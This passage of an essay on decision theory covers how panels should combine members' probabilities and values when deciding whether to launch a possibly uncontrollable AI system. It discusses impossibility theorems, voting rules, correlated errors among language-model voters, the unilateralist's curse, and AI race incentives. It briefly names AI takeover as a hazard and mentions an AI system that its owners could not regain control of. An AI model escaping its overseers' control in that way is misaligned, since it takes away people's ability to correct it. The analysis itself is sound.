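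Both prefer the second policy, but a robot with fixed weights can't carry it out. With equal weights it always halves the cake, because 20 + 20 is more than 30. If one person's weight is more than twice the other's, that person gets the whole cake whatever its colour. A robot that starts with equal weights and updates them gives Alice the whole cake after seeing red, because her weight is then 90% and the other person's is 10%.

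This is spurious unanimity, as described in earlier sections. No single probability would make both people prefer the second policy, because Alice prefers it only if the chance of red is above 2/3 and Bob only if it is below 1/3. Choosing the policy would also violate statewise dominance, because the total is 10 lower whatever the colour. Mongin would therefore say that their agreement gives an observer no reason to favour it.

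Critch's case for the theorem is about bargaining, so it doesn't depend on such an observer. If the principals will share a system only on terms that suit them, they may not share one at all unless they can settle bets of this kind. That is a good reason to accept a deal when the alternative is a race and the principals bear the consequences themselves. It is a weaker reason when most of the people at risk took no part in the bargaining.

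### The panel after the warning sign

A gave the earlier warning sign a 10.3% chance of appearing and B gave it 19%. If they start with equal weights, A's new weight under Critch's theorem is 0.103/(0.103 + 0.19), or 35%, and B's is 65%. Raiffa's method produces the same weights, which bring the linear pool to the 42.3% that Bayes' rule requires. However, Raiffa's method changes only how much each member's beliefs count, while under Critch's theorem B's values also gain influence.

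After the sign, both members want to hold, since launching is now worth −0.98 to A and −0.89 to B. Now suppose the engineers offer a restricted launch. It brings the full benefit if the system is controllable. If not, it has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe and otherwise leaves the status quo unchanged.

| | A | B | Average with equal weights | Average with weights of 35% and 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
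| **Probability that the system is uncontrollable** | 3.9% | 63.2% | 33.5% | 42.3% |
| **Expected utility of the restricted launch** | 0.18 | −0.14 | 0.02 | −0.02 |

A fears catastrophe far more than B, but only A still wants to launch, because A thinks the system is probably controllable. The panel launches if it keeps equal weights and holds if it updates them. With equal weights, it would have planned in advance to hold, because before the sign, a promise to launch in this case was a gain of 0.103 × 0.18 = 0.019 for A and a loss of 0.19 × 0.14, or about 0.026, for B. If the panel went back to equal weights after every observation, it would keep breaking its own plans.

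Enough evidence can remove nearly all of a member's influence. Suppose tests prove that the system is uncontrollable, which A thought 1% likely and B thought 30% likely. The weights become 3% for A and 97% for B. If the panel must then choose between the status quo and a gamble with known chances of the benefit and catastrophe, it will accept a catastrophe risk of up to 22%, compared with 3.7% under equal weights.

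This is hard to justify on the merits. Once the tests are in, A and B agree about the system, and the result does not support B's view of how bad a catastrophe would be. A has lost a say over values because of a poor prediction about engineering. Critch concedes that the imaginary coin mixes facts with values in a way that people often consider a mistake, and presents it as a mathematical device.

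A may also want to leave the deal. A agreed to it expecting A's weight to increase, and may regard the sign as bad luck, since even A gave it about a one-in-ten chance of appearing. Critch and Russell say that such contracts could make negotiations more successful only if the principals stay willing to honour them after the bets are settled.

Desai and colleagues used a simulated robot on a frozen lake to study how a losing principal would see the deal. One principal wanted the robot to reach goal 1 and believed every move would succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed 20% of moves would slip. In a world without slips, the robot first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves, which the second principal would have given a 17% chance. In a world with slips, the first move slipped, and the first principal's weight immediately fell to zero.

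At each step, the researchers ran 100 simulations to estimate what the losing principal could still expect to get. The second principal's expectations stayed high until the robot turned, then fell sharply. The first principal could expect nothing after a single slip. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that people in this position may be tempted to stop cooperating. The experiment shows when that temptation would arise, but the simulated principals could not act on it. Real principals might try to take back control, and a powerful AI system that its owners could not regain control of would be dangerous for other reasons.

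The theorem also assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If A suspects that B has seen evidence A hasn't, A should try to learn from B instead of betting against B. Critch suggests that principals might trade some of their weight for information, but leaves the terms of such a trade to future work. Two other problems remain open. The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights, so a machine that ignores one principal completely can still be Pareto optimal. And principals may gain by misreporting their beliefs or values.

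### Utilities that depend on the state

A panel that adds up expected utilities behaves like a single person whose values change with the facts. If tests prove the system controllable, the updated weights are 59% for A and 41% for B, and the weighted average of their utilities for catastrophe is −30.1. If tests prove it uncontrollable, the average is −3.5. Someone with a 15.5% probability of an uncontrollable system and these two utilities for catastrophe would value launching at 0.845 − 0.155 × 3.5, or about 0.295, the same as the panel, and would agree with the panel about every other option.

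Savage's theory rules out anyone who values the same outcome differently in different states. Dropping this restriction removes the contradiction in Mongin's impossibility theorem. Mongin examined this approach in 1998 and argued against it, according to *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty* (Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud, 2007).

One reason for doubt is that neither A nor B thinks a catastrophe would be less bad if the system were uncontrollable. The panel's figure is so much smaller in that state only because A, who minds catastrophe most, thought the state unlikely, so a figure that looks like a measure of value partly reflects beliefs.

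Another is that the 15.5% is arbitrary. A higher probability for a state can always make up for lower utilities in it, so these three sets of figures produce exactly the same preferences:

| Panel's probability that the system is uncontrollable | Benefit, if controllable | Benefit, if uncontrollable | Catastrophe, if controllable | Catastrophe, if uncontrollable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **15.5%** | 1 | 1 | −30.1 | −3.5 |
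| **2.1%** | 0.86 | 7.3 | −26 | −26 |
| **50%** | 1.69 | 0.31 | −50.9 | −1.1 |

The first row gives the benefit the same value in both states, and the second row gives catastrophe the same value in both states. No row does both, which is the original contradiction in another form. If the panel had to publish a risk estimate, its preferences would give it no reason to choose 15.5% over 2.1%. According to Gajdos and colleagues, Mongin also showed that state-dependent utilities no longer remove the impossibility once something other than preferences settles people's probabilities.

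### Groups without a precise probability

The members might instead lack precise probabilities, as many people do when they think about AI. In a common model, such a person values each option at its lowest expected utility across all the probabilities they consider possible. This change does not help by itself. Gajdos and colleagues proved that if people's values are varied enough, a group that reasons this way and respects unanimity must copy one member, even if all the members consider the same probabilities possible.

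In their example, two people have no idea which of two states is the actual one. The first values outcome *x* at 0 and outcome *y* at 1, and the second has the opposite values. One option gives *x* in one state and *y* in the other. Each person judges this option by its worst case and values it at 0, so the average of their values is 0. But *x* and *y* each have an average value of 0.5, so a group that applied the worst-case rule to these averages would value the option at 0.5. The two results differ, even though the people agree about the facts, because each person's worst case is in a different state.

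Adding up such valuations works only if the group again gives up statewise dominance. Gajdos and colleagues mention that the group could instead value each option at the lowest figure any member gives it. The panel would then value launching at 0.10 and would launch. This rule respects unanimity, but they say it is unclear what other principles it satisfies.

The group could also give up a complete ranking. The most limited version ranks one option above another only when every member does, and otherwise leaves the two unranked. Such a group ranks launching above holding. It also never violates statewise dominance in cases like the two bets, because A and B disagree about which outcome is better in each state, so the group ranks neither outcome above the other. But this approach gives no guidance on any choice where the members disagree.

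To say more, the group needs its own utility and its own set of probabilities. It would judge one option at least as good as another when the option's expected utility is at least as high under every probability in the set. The 2016 result of Danan and colleagues applies to groups like this, but it concerns overlapping ranges, so it does not help A and B, who have precise estimates of 1% and 30%.

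In the earlier example, A's range is 0.5% to 5% and B's is 4% to 40%, so the panel may use only the overlap, 4% to 5%. Neither member can rank launching against holding, because each would launch at the bottom of their range and hold at the top. But the panel's averaged utility of −26 gives it a limit of 3.7%, and its whole range is above that, so it holds. The Pareto principle has therefore made the panel more decisive than either member.

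Neither A nor B judges holding to be at least as good as launching, so under Kurata and Nakamura's principle about shared doubts, the panel shouldn't either. This principle pushes the group towards a larger set of probabilities, while the ordinary principle pushes it towards a smaller one.

Both principles become much less demanding if they apply only to options whose possible outcomes, and gambles between those outcomes, all members rank in the same way. Danan and colleagues proved that the group's probabilities must then be weighted averages of its members'. In the example with ranges, the panel could use any part of the interval from 0.5% to 40%. The corresponding result from Kurata and Nakamura sets a minimum by requiring the panel's set to contain a weighted average of every pair of probabilities, one from A's range and one from B's. The set must therefore include everything from 4%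 to 5%, the values both consider possible.

The minimum matters because Danan's result alone would let a group choose a convenient probability. Suppose a reform is worth 30 to everyone in a good state and −70 in a bad one, so it needs at least a 70% chance of the good state. Ann puts that chance between 60% and 80%, and Bob puts it between 20% and 30%. Neither judges the reform at least as good as the status quo, yet the group could adopt 80% as its only probability and go ahead. The new condition prevents this by requiring the group to also consider some probability between 30% and 60%.

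In the model behind Nakamura's theorem, each person gives every probability an allowance, which is zero for the most plausible ones and larger for the rest. One option counts as at least as good as another if, under every probability, its expected utility falls short by no more than that probability's allowance. Under the full Pareto principle, the group's allowance for any probability must be at least as large as each member's allowance multiplied by that member's weight. The group must give some probability an allowance of zero, so every member with any weight must give it zero too. If A's and B's most plausible figures differ by even a tenth of a percentage point, A or B must therefore have zero weight.

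Doubts about values cause less trouble. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, January 2026) studies people who know the chances but aren't sure of their own utilities. Its main theorem describes what a group can do, rather than adding another impossibility. For each way of picking one utility function per member, the group must consider some weighted sum of those functions. If A's utility for catastrophe were somewhere between −50 and −20 and B's between −10 and −2, the panel could meet this condition with a single utility anywhere from −20 to −10. The panel would also satisfy the ordinary Pareto principle, as long as A and B agreed about the risk.

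### When the group still has to choose

An incomplete ranking can leave launching and holding unranked, but a panel that does nothing has in effect chosen to hold. Suppose the panel respects only agreements between people with the same values, and uses every probability from A's 1% to B's 30%. On the original scale, launching is worth between 0.73 and −7.10, and holding is worth 0. On the scale from 0 to 1, launching is worth between 0.99 and 0.70, and holding is worth 0.824. Holding falls within launching's range on both scales, so the panel can't rank the two options on either.

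The panel could treat holding as the default and launch only if launching is better at every probability in its set. This is appealing when a mistake can't be undone, but the result depends on which option counts as the default. If the system were already running and the panel treated leaving it on as the default, the same rule would keep it running on the same evidence.

The panel could also look for a single probability that respects its members' doubts in cases where their values agree. Kurata and Nakamura show that this probability has to lie between every pair of probabilities the members might pick. If two members have precise estimates of 1% and 30%, any probability between those works. No probability works for members with ranges of 0.5% to 5% and 4% to 40%, because it would have to be 4% if both picked 4% and 5% if both picked 5%.

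A third approach separates the comparisons a group can defend from the choices it makes. The incomplete ranking includes only comparisons that are true at every probability in the set, and another rule decides the rest. Danan and colleagues proposed valuing each option at a weighted average of its lowest and highest expected utilities. The most cautious version uses only the lowest, and under it the panel holds on both scales.

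The panel would again overrule its members, since A and B both still want to launch. To follow them, it would have to give the worst case less than about 9% of the weight on the original scale, or less than about 57% on the scale from 0 to 1. A's and B's opinions don't determine this weight, because each has a precise probability and doesn't need a rule for handling a range, so the panel has to decide for itself how cautious to be.

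## Voting on verdicts or on reasons

Many groups decide by counting yes-or-no votes, without stating probabilities or utilities. Members can vote on the decision itself, or they can vote on the reasons and then work out which decision follows. The two methods can give opposite results even when every member reasons correctly.

### The discursive dilemma

Suppose A and B take on a third member, C, who puts the risk of launching at 2% and would accept up to 10%. The three agree that the panel will launch if the risk is below 5% and the benefit would justify a 5% risk, and that otherwise it will hold.

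| | Is the risk below 5%? | Would the benefit justify a 5% risk? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | yes | no | no |
| **B** | no | yes | no |
| **C** | yes | yes | yes |
| **Majority** | yes | yes | no |

Two of the three members accept each premise, so a panel that votes on the premises launches. But two of the three also think the system fails the test, so a panel that votes on the decision holds. (A and B would both still like to launch, since each puts the risk below their own limit. But the test applies the same 5% to everyone, and neither of them thinks the system passes it.)

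In 1986, the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager described how a court's majority verdict can conflict with the majority's views on the reasons for it. In a typical case, a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge doubts that the contract was valid, another doubts that the defendant broke it, and a third doubts neither. A different majority accepts each premise, but only the third judge belongs to both majorities, so two of the three judges find the defendant not liable. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, point out that any group that reasons its way to decisions can face the same difficulty, which they call the discursive dilemma.

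List and Pettit proved that replacing majority voting with some other rule does not solve the problem. If the questions include two premises and whether both are true, no rule can meet all of these requirements:

- It works for every combination of opinions the members might have, as long as each member is consistent.
- It treats members alike.
- It treats propositions alike, so if exactly the same members accept two propositions, the group gives the same answer on both.
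- The group's answers are complete and consistent, and include everything that follows from them.

The panel illustrates the proof. Exactly two members accept that the risk is below 5%, two accept that the benefit would justify a 5% risk, and two accept that the system fails the test. A rule that treats all members alike and all propositions alike can use only the number of votes, so it must accept all three statements or reject all three. Accepting all three is contradictory, and so is rejecting all three, because the system would then pass even though the risk is too high and the benefit too small. The same tie can arise in any larger panel with an odd number of members. In a panel with an even number of members, if half accept a premise and half reject it, the premise and its opposite get the same number of votes, so the rule must accept both or neither.

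A group can avoid the impossibility by giving up one of the requirements. Majority voting is consistent if the members can be lined up from left to right so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. The group then always agrees with its middle member. A, B and C can't be lined up like this, because C would have to be between the other two for the premises but at one end for the decision. The panel could also require a supermajority for every statement. With three statements, requiring more than two-thirds of the votes guarantees consistency, but A, B and C would then not agree on any of them.

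Most groups would probably find it easier to give some questions priority. They can vote on the premises and accept whatever follows, but they must first agree on which questions are the premises. Someone who is more confident in a decision to hold than in either premise may prefer to reason backwards from the decision.

### Overruling everyone

A majority vote on each of two premises can overrule most of the panel, but it can't overrule a unanimous vote to hold. Any two majorities share at least one member, who accepts both premises and so wouldn't vote to hold. With three premises, majority votes can overrule even a unanimous panel. In an example from List and Pettit, workers must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a guard against electrocution. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the guard would work and that they could bear the loss of pay. But each worker rejects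 one of the three premises, so all of them vote against giving up the rise.

The same thing can happen to reasons for caution. Suppose a panel must hold a launch if it believes in any one of three hazards: the system might take over, people might misuse it, or the launch might start a war. Each of its three members, D, E and F, believes in a different hazard.

| | Takeover | Misuse | War | Hold? |
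|---|---|---|---|---|
| **D** | yes | no | no | yes |
| **E** | no | yes | no | yes |
| **F** | no | no | yes | yes |
| **Majority** | no | no | no | yes |

All three members want to hold off on launching. But for each hazard, a majority denies that it exists, so a panel that votes on the hazards one by one finds no danger and launches.

The panel could prevent this by counting a hazard as real once a third of its members believe in it. If everyone believes in at least one of the three hazards, at least one hazard must reach that quota. But Nehring proved that changing the quotas works only for simple tests. Suppose a panel must hold if the system failed at least two of four safety checks. In one case, half the members think it failed only check 1 and the other half think it failed only check 2. They all want to launch, so half the votes must not be enough to record a failure. In another,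 everyone thinks the system failed check 1, and a third of the members think it also failed check 2, a third check 3, and a third check 4. They all want to hold, so a third of the votes must be enough. No quota satisfies both conditions, and setting different quotas for different checks doesn't help.

Nehring's general theorem covers groups that vote separately on each criterion for a decision, where accepting one more criterion never turns a yes into a no. If there are at least five criteria and none can settle the decision alone, every voting rule except dictatorship will sometimes contradict a verdict that all members share.

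Mongin (2008), in *Factoring out the impossibility of logical aggregation*, reached a related result using the same pattern of votes as the three hazards. If the questions are connected richly enough, and a group settles each basic question from the votes on that question alone and keeps every judgement its members share, then the group must have a dictator. Mongin blames the requirement to keep unanimous judgements, since he thinks agreement for conflicting reasons carries no weight. He also suggests that economists might do better to use probabilities instead of yes-or-no judgements.

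### The same panel with probabilities

Suppose D, E and F each give a 90% probability to the hazard they believe in and 5% to each of the others, and treat the hazards as independent. Each then puts the chance of avoiding all three at 0.10 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 9%, and the chance of at least one at 91%. If the panel pools these 91% estimates linearly, it also gets 91%.

The panel could instead pool the probabilities for each hazard and then combine the results. The average of 90%, 5% and 5% is 33%, so if the hazards are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (2/3)³, or 70%. With geometric pooling, each hazard gets 23% and the chance of at least one is 54%.

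On any of these figures, the panel should hold unless it would accept a very high risk. The yes-or-no vote led it to launch because, on each of the three hazards, two members who thought the hazard 5% likely outvoted one who thought it 90% likely, and the panel then treated the hazard as impossible. With averaging, the high estimate still raises the panel's probability for each hazard, and the three moderate risks add up to a large one.

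The fall from 91% to 70% is a smaller loss of the same kind, but which figure is better is less clear here. Linear pooling doesn't preserve independence. To get 91%, the panel must treat the hazards as alternatives, with a 3% chance that takeover and misuse are both real instead of the 11% that independence implies. Nehring objects that such a pooled verdict doesn't follow from the group's probabilities for the separate events, so the group can't give those probabilities as its reasons.

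### Premise-based pooling

*Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two* (Dietrich and List, 2017) develops premise-based pooling, the method that gives 70%. The group chooses some basic events as its premises, sets its probability for each premise using only the members' probabilities for that premise, and works out its other probabilities from these. The method requires eventwise independence for the premises but not for artificial combinations. Dietrich and List acknowledge that no formal test shows which events are basic.

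The group also needs an assumption about how the premises are correlated. If each hazard has a probability of 33%, the chance of at least one could be anything from 33%, if they always occur together, to 100%, if exactly one of them must occur. D, E and F all treat the hazards as independent, which gives 70%. If they suspected that a rushed launch would make all three more likely, but still put each at 33% overall, the chance of at least one hazard would be lower and the chance of several at once would be higher.

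Dietrich and List proved that if the premises are connected in certain ways and the group is certain of whatever all its members are certain of, the group's probability for each premise must be a weighted average of the members' probabilities, with the same weights for every premise. This is much better than the result for yes-or-no judgements, where similar conditions lead to dictatorship.

For three logically unconnected hazards, the theorem requires the group to keep shared certainties about combinations as well. The panel can't always do this if it treats the hazards as independent when recombining them. If D, E and F were each certain of a different hazard and ruled out the other two, all of them would be certain of at least one hazard, but the panel would still put the probability of at least one at 70%. Dietrich and List suggest that such a shared certainty may be spurious. They also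 prove versions of the theorem that require the group to keep only shared certainties about the premises or about how one premise implies another. These versions need closer logical connections between the premises.

### When overruling everyone is justified

Using probabilities doesn't remove every conflict with unanimity. Nehring shows this with six independent events, which could be the failures of six safeguards. Suppose three hazards have two safeguards each, and a hazard causes a catastrophe only if both fail. Each of three members gives two safeguards a 50% chance of failing and the other four a 10% chance. Each safeguard gets 50% from one member and 10% from the other two.

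| | Each member doubts both safeguards against one hazard | Each member doubts one safeguard against each of two hazards |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk according to every member** | 26% | 11% |
| **Panel's risk, averaging safeguard by safeguard** | 15% | 15% |

If the highest acceptable risk is 17.6%, all the members want to hold in the first case and launch in the second. But the panel has the same three estimates for every safeguard in both cases. If it treats its members alike and pools their estimates one safeguard at a time, it must reach the same decision in both cases, so in one case it overrules every member. The members share values and disagree only about probabilities.

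Nehring thinks this is hard to defend in matters of shared self-interest but can be right in matters of shared responsibility, as when the two investors became trustees for a child. The argument against it is that if the hazards are independent and the members have already shared all they know, their verdicts add no relevant information to their opinions about the separate hazards. Suppose D feared all three hazards and E and F feared none. Each hazard would have the same support as before, but two of the three members would now vote to launch. If the hazards are unrelated, it is hard to see why it should matter which member fears which.

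This is a reasonable case for preferring 70% to 91%, but a poor defence of the majority vote, which ignored how worried the members were. Nehring also leaves open what to do when people share a responsibility but also have a legitimate interest of their own. Members of an AI panel are in this position, since a catastrophe could kill them too.

An outsider may also have reason to be more cautious than a unanimous panel. In an example from *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024), an act gains 1 in either of two good states and loses 2 in a bad one. If all the experts are certain of the same good state, a decision-maker can trust them and act. If some are certain of one good state and the rest are certain of the other, they all recommend acting, but some of them must be badly wrong. The decision-maker may then doubt them all and choose the safe option.

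### How many votes to launch

A group that votes only on the decision still has to choose how many votes a launch requires. Suppose five members have the same values but make mistakes. Each has an 80% chance of approving a launch that would turn out well and a 20% chance of approving one that would turn out badly.

| Votes needed to launch | Bad launches approved, independent errors | Good launches blocked, independent errors | Bad launches approved, correlated errors | Good launches blocked, correlated errors |
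|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One (any member may act)** | 67% | 0.03% | 45% | 4% |
| **Three (majority)** | 6% | 6% | 16% | 16% |
| **Four (supermajority)** | 0.7% | 26% | 9% | 27% |
| **Five (any member has a veto)** | 0.03% | 67% | 4% | 45% |

If members make errors independently, giving each of them a veto stops nearly all bad launches but also two-thirds of the good ones. The best rule depends on how common bad proposals are and how much worse it is to approve a bad one than to block a good one. A strict rule is easy to justify if a mistaken launch could kill everyone.

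But strict rules protect much less when members make the same mistakes. The last two columns use a model from *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026), with a correlation of 0.6 between the members' underlying judgements. A bad launch gets past five members who can each veto it 3.6% of the time, over a hundred times as often as when their errors are independent. Adding members to a majority vote doesn't help much either, because its error rate never falls below about 14%, compared with 20% for one person deciding alone.

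Li and Hai analysed 174,384 votes by 28 language models on whether to accept factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to trick questions. The correlation between open-weight models from different families averaged about 0.6. Repeated answers from the same model were so similar that a majority of three was hardly better than one. Setting the threshold for acceptance according to how serious each kind of mistake was and the measured correlations reduced losses by about 16% compared with majority voting. About four-fifths of that improvement came from considering the seriousness of mistakes. When members' errors are more closely correlated on bad proposals than on good ones, a unanimous yes can be weaker evidence than a divided vote. A human panel whose members have all read the same reports could have this problem too.

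### The unilateralist's curse

Sometimes several people or organisations have no voting rule, and any one of them can act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that such groups act too often, even if every member cares only about the common good. In their model, each agent estimates the value of an action with a random error and acts if the estimate is positive. The estimates are right on average, but the action happens whenever the highest one is positive. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single agent has a 16% chance of acting. With four agents, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%.

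In one historical example of the unilateralist's curse, a landowner named Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so but hadn't, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland. The curse also works in reverse when any one party can block an action, as with vetoes in the UN Security Council, because the most pessimistic party then decides.

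*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the name to a race to build artificial general intelligence, but describes a different mechanism. The developers who most fear a catastrophe and trust their rivals' safety work less than their own have the strongest incentive to launch first. Correcting errors of judgement would not remove that incentive.

When errors are the problem, agents can share their evidence, or each can allow for the curse privately by asking, before acting, how valuable the action probably is given that everyone else has decided against it. In one version of the model, two agents should each act only if their estimate of its value is above 0.54, and four agents only if it is above 1. Agents can also agree to follow a majority vote, which did nearly as well as knowing the true value in a simulation with five agents.

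Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those able to act may be biased towards acting, because people who thought the project was a bad idea never developed the means to carry it out. A vote among the companies able to build a dangerous AI system would have this flaw. Voting is also limited to correcting mistakes. If the voters disagree about values, as A and B do, a majority vote decides whose values prevail but doesn't show that those values are right.

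The main objection to discouraging people from acting alone is that such action has sometimes done good in the past. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which exposed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues concede that such defiance may have done more good than harm overall, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against their proposal. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse was a useful corrective. The historical record is a poor guide to a launch that could kill everyone, because it contains only mistakes that humanity survived.

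## What groups deciding about AI should combine

On the original scale, A and B's panel launches if it combines their verdicts or their expected utilities, and holds if it combines their probabilities and utilities separately. The impossibility theorems don't determine which a group should combine, and hardly anyone has asked the question about AI. Critch's work on machines with two principals is an exception, and *Robust Social Planning* cites Jones's model of AI risk. Most of the literature is about groups in general, so any conclusion about a real AI agreement is an inference from that general theory.

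### The case for each method

A panel that combines probabilities and utilities separately can publish both a risk estimate and a limit on acceptable risk. Critics can then challenge either number, and new test results change only the estimate. The panel can also take its values from people other than its members. But it must sometimes overrule its members' unanimous preference, and its choice of a common utility scale can determine whether the panel decides to launch.

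Adding up expected utilities needs a common scale too, but it never overrules a unanimous group. It suits partners who are deciding whether to put their own money into a joint venture and would walk away from terms they disliked. It uses evidence poorly, because it would preserve mistakes like that of the two engineers who each knew of a different failed safeguard.

Verdicts are easy to collect and don't require a scale. With only two options and a majority vote, nobody can gain by voting against their own preference. But a vote gives no information about how close each member was to the opposite answer, or why.

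The best method depends largely on the decision. If members have different evidence, they should share it before they combine anything, because no formula can reliably recover it from their conclusions. If the risk falls mostly on people outside the group, the members are in the position of Nehring's trustees, and their unanimous preference does not amount to consent from the people at risk. This makes the case for combining probabilities and utilities separately much stronger, since the utilities should reflect what is at stake for everyone affected.

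Reversibility matters because a group can correct a mistaken verdict if the damage is small and the choice can be undone. It also creates new options. For example, if engineers could find out with certainty within a year whether the system is controllable, the panel would launch only if it was.

| | Best choice now | Value of that choice | Value of waiting for the test | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
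| **A** | launch | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| **B** | launch | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| **A's probability, B's utilities** | launch | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| **B's probability, A's utilities** | hold | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| **Panel, averaging both** | hold | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

If the loss from a year's delay is less than 0.02, everyone in the table prefers to wait, including the two hypothetical people. A and B would therefore still agree to wait if either adopted the other's beliefs or values, and all three methods would give the same answer. Real tests are less reliable than this one, and B, who cares most about people now alive, might think the loss is greater than 0.02. Even so, the panel would probably do better to look for options like this than to argue about how to aggregate opinions on launching today.

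### Holding is also a gamble

So far, the example has given holding a fixed utility of 0, as if nothing could go wrong. But a world without the system could still suffer a nuclear war or a pandemic that the system would have prevented. Someone who expects such a disaster will accept more risk from AI, so a difference in beliefs can look like a difference in values.

Suppose B shares A's values, so both rate a lasting status quo at 0, the benefit at 1 and any catastrophe at −50. A thinks holding is safe. B thinks it carries a 32% chance of some other catastrophe that is just as bad. Holding is then worth 0.32 × −50 = −16 to B. If we rescale B's values so that holding is 0 and the benefit is 1, catastrophe is −2, as in the original example.

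| | A | B | Panel, averaging probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk from launching** | 1% | 30% | 15.5% |
| **Risk from holding** | 0% | 32% | 16% |
| **Expected utility of launching** | 0.49 | −14.30 | −6.91 |
| **Expected utility of holding** | 0 | −16 | −8 |

The panel now launches, but it held when it treated B's −2 as a value. Both versions of B would make the same choice between launching and holding, so the panel can't use that choice to tell them apart. It has to ask both members what they think will happen if it holds. Views about other catastrophes belong in the probabilities, where evidence can change them. In the original example, B's −2 was a value and would stay in the utilities.

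Jones's model of AI and economic growth contains the same mixture. These are the highest acceptable one-time risks of human extinction:

| How fast extra consumption loses its value | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Slowly** | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| **Faster** | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
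| **Fastest** | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The rows differ in values and the columns in forecasts of what AI would achieve. Two board members in the bottom row could have different limits, 1.9% and 26.5%, only because one of them expects AI to cure diseases. Medical evidence might narrow that gap, but it would not narrow the gap between two people in the first column with limits of 35% and 1.9%, who differ in values.

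Caring more about the distant future can also move the limit in either direction. In the bottom row, with infinite consumption, a much lower discount rate cuts the limit from 2.6% to 0.9% if AI does not affect the death rate. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the limit from 26.9% to 91%, because future generations would live longer too. Jones also expects poor people to accept more risk than rich people, since extra consumption matters more to them. If so, a board of wealthy executives may not represent the people affected, even if its members have thought carefully about everyone's safety.

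Even if a group agreed on its values, its decision could still depend on small differences in its risk estimate. In a simpler version of the model, each year of using AI raises consumption by about 10% and carries a small risk of extinction. Suppose the value of extra consumption falls slowly as people consume more. If the yearly risk is 1%, society should use AI for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold and carries a total extinction risk of one in three. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should stop at once. A and B's panel can change its risk estimate by more than a factor of two by switching from linear to geometric pooling.

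Jones's original model leaves out delay and spending on safety, but later work has begun to add them. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, an online extension of the model, adds the option of a pause. The August 2025 version, which corrects an error in the code, finds that some pause is best in certain cases. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, lists a follow-up paper on how much to spend to reduce the risk. In the 2023 figures, an American life is valued at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, or two and a half years of average consumption. This suggests that the right amount to spend could be large.

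### The duel as a race

The duellists resemble two AI developers who could agree to slow down together. With the duel's numbers, winning is worth 1, losing −5 and a mutual slowdown 0, and each developer is 85% confident of winning. Racing then has an expected value of 0.10 for each, so both refuse to slow down.

But not every race is like a duel. If the developer that came second lost only 0.5, the race would be worth 0.25 to each developer at even odds, and both could want it without disagreeing about anything. The refusal has to rest on conflicting beliefs only when a developer would lose more by coming second than it would gain by winning.

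Suppose both developers also accept that racing creates a 1% chance of a catastrophe as bad for each of them as losing. The race is still worth 0.99 × 0.10 − 0.01 × 5 = 0.049 to each, so they still race. Neither calculation includes the bystanders who would die. A regulator would have two reasons to ignore the developers' agreement: it depends on conflicting forecasts, and most of the people at risk took no part in it.

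In public, the leading developers say the opposite of what the duellists say. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower progress, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety* quotes an earlier statement that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause". If these statements are sincere, the companies have a different problem from the duellists, because a duellist can back out alone and live, while a developer who slows down alone may lose the race. The companies could then keep racing even though they would all prefer a mutual slowdown, and they would need a way to check that rivals were keeping to the deal.

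It is hard to know whether they are sincere. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of arguing for concentrating power in Anthropic. A company also risks little by calling for a slowdown if it expects its rivals to refuse.

Amodei's plan includes possible agreements with rival governments, which ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists in order of difficulty. The easiest is a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release is harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself is harder still. One likely reason is that the country that expects to win would lose the most from a speed limit, while a country can accept a weapons ban whoever it thinks is ahead. Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. If he is right, rivals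 could agree to a speed limit even if they disagree about who would win without one.

### What the signers of AI agreements agree on

The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, launched its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that this will be safe and controllable. The AI Safety Newsletter reported over 50,000 signatures. The signers included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Barack Obama's national security adviser, Susan Rice.

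*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) collects the reasons some of them published. Bengio wants systems that cannot harm people through misalignment or misuse, and wants the public to have more say. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore considers superintelligent machines dangerous, immoral and unnecessary. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objects to AI that grooms children and makes money from advertising.

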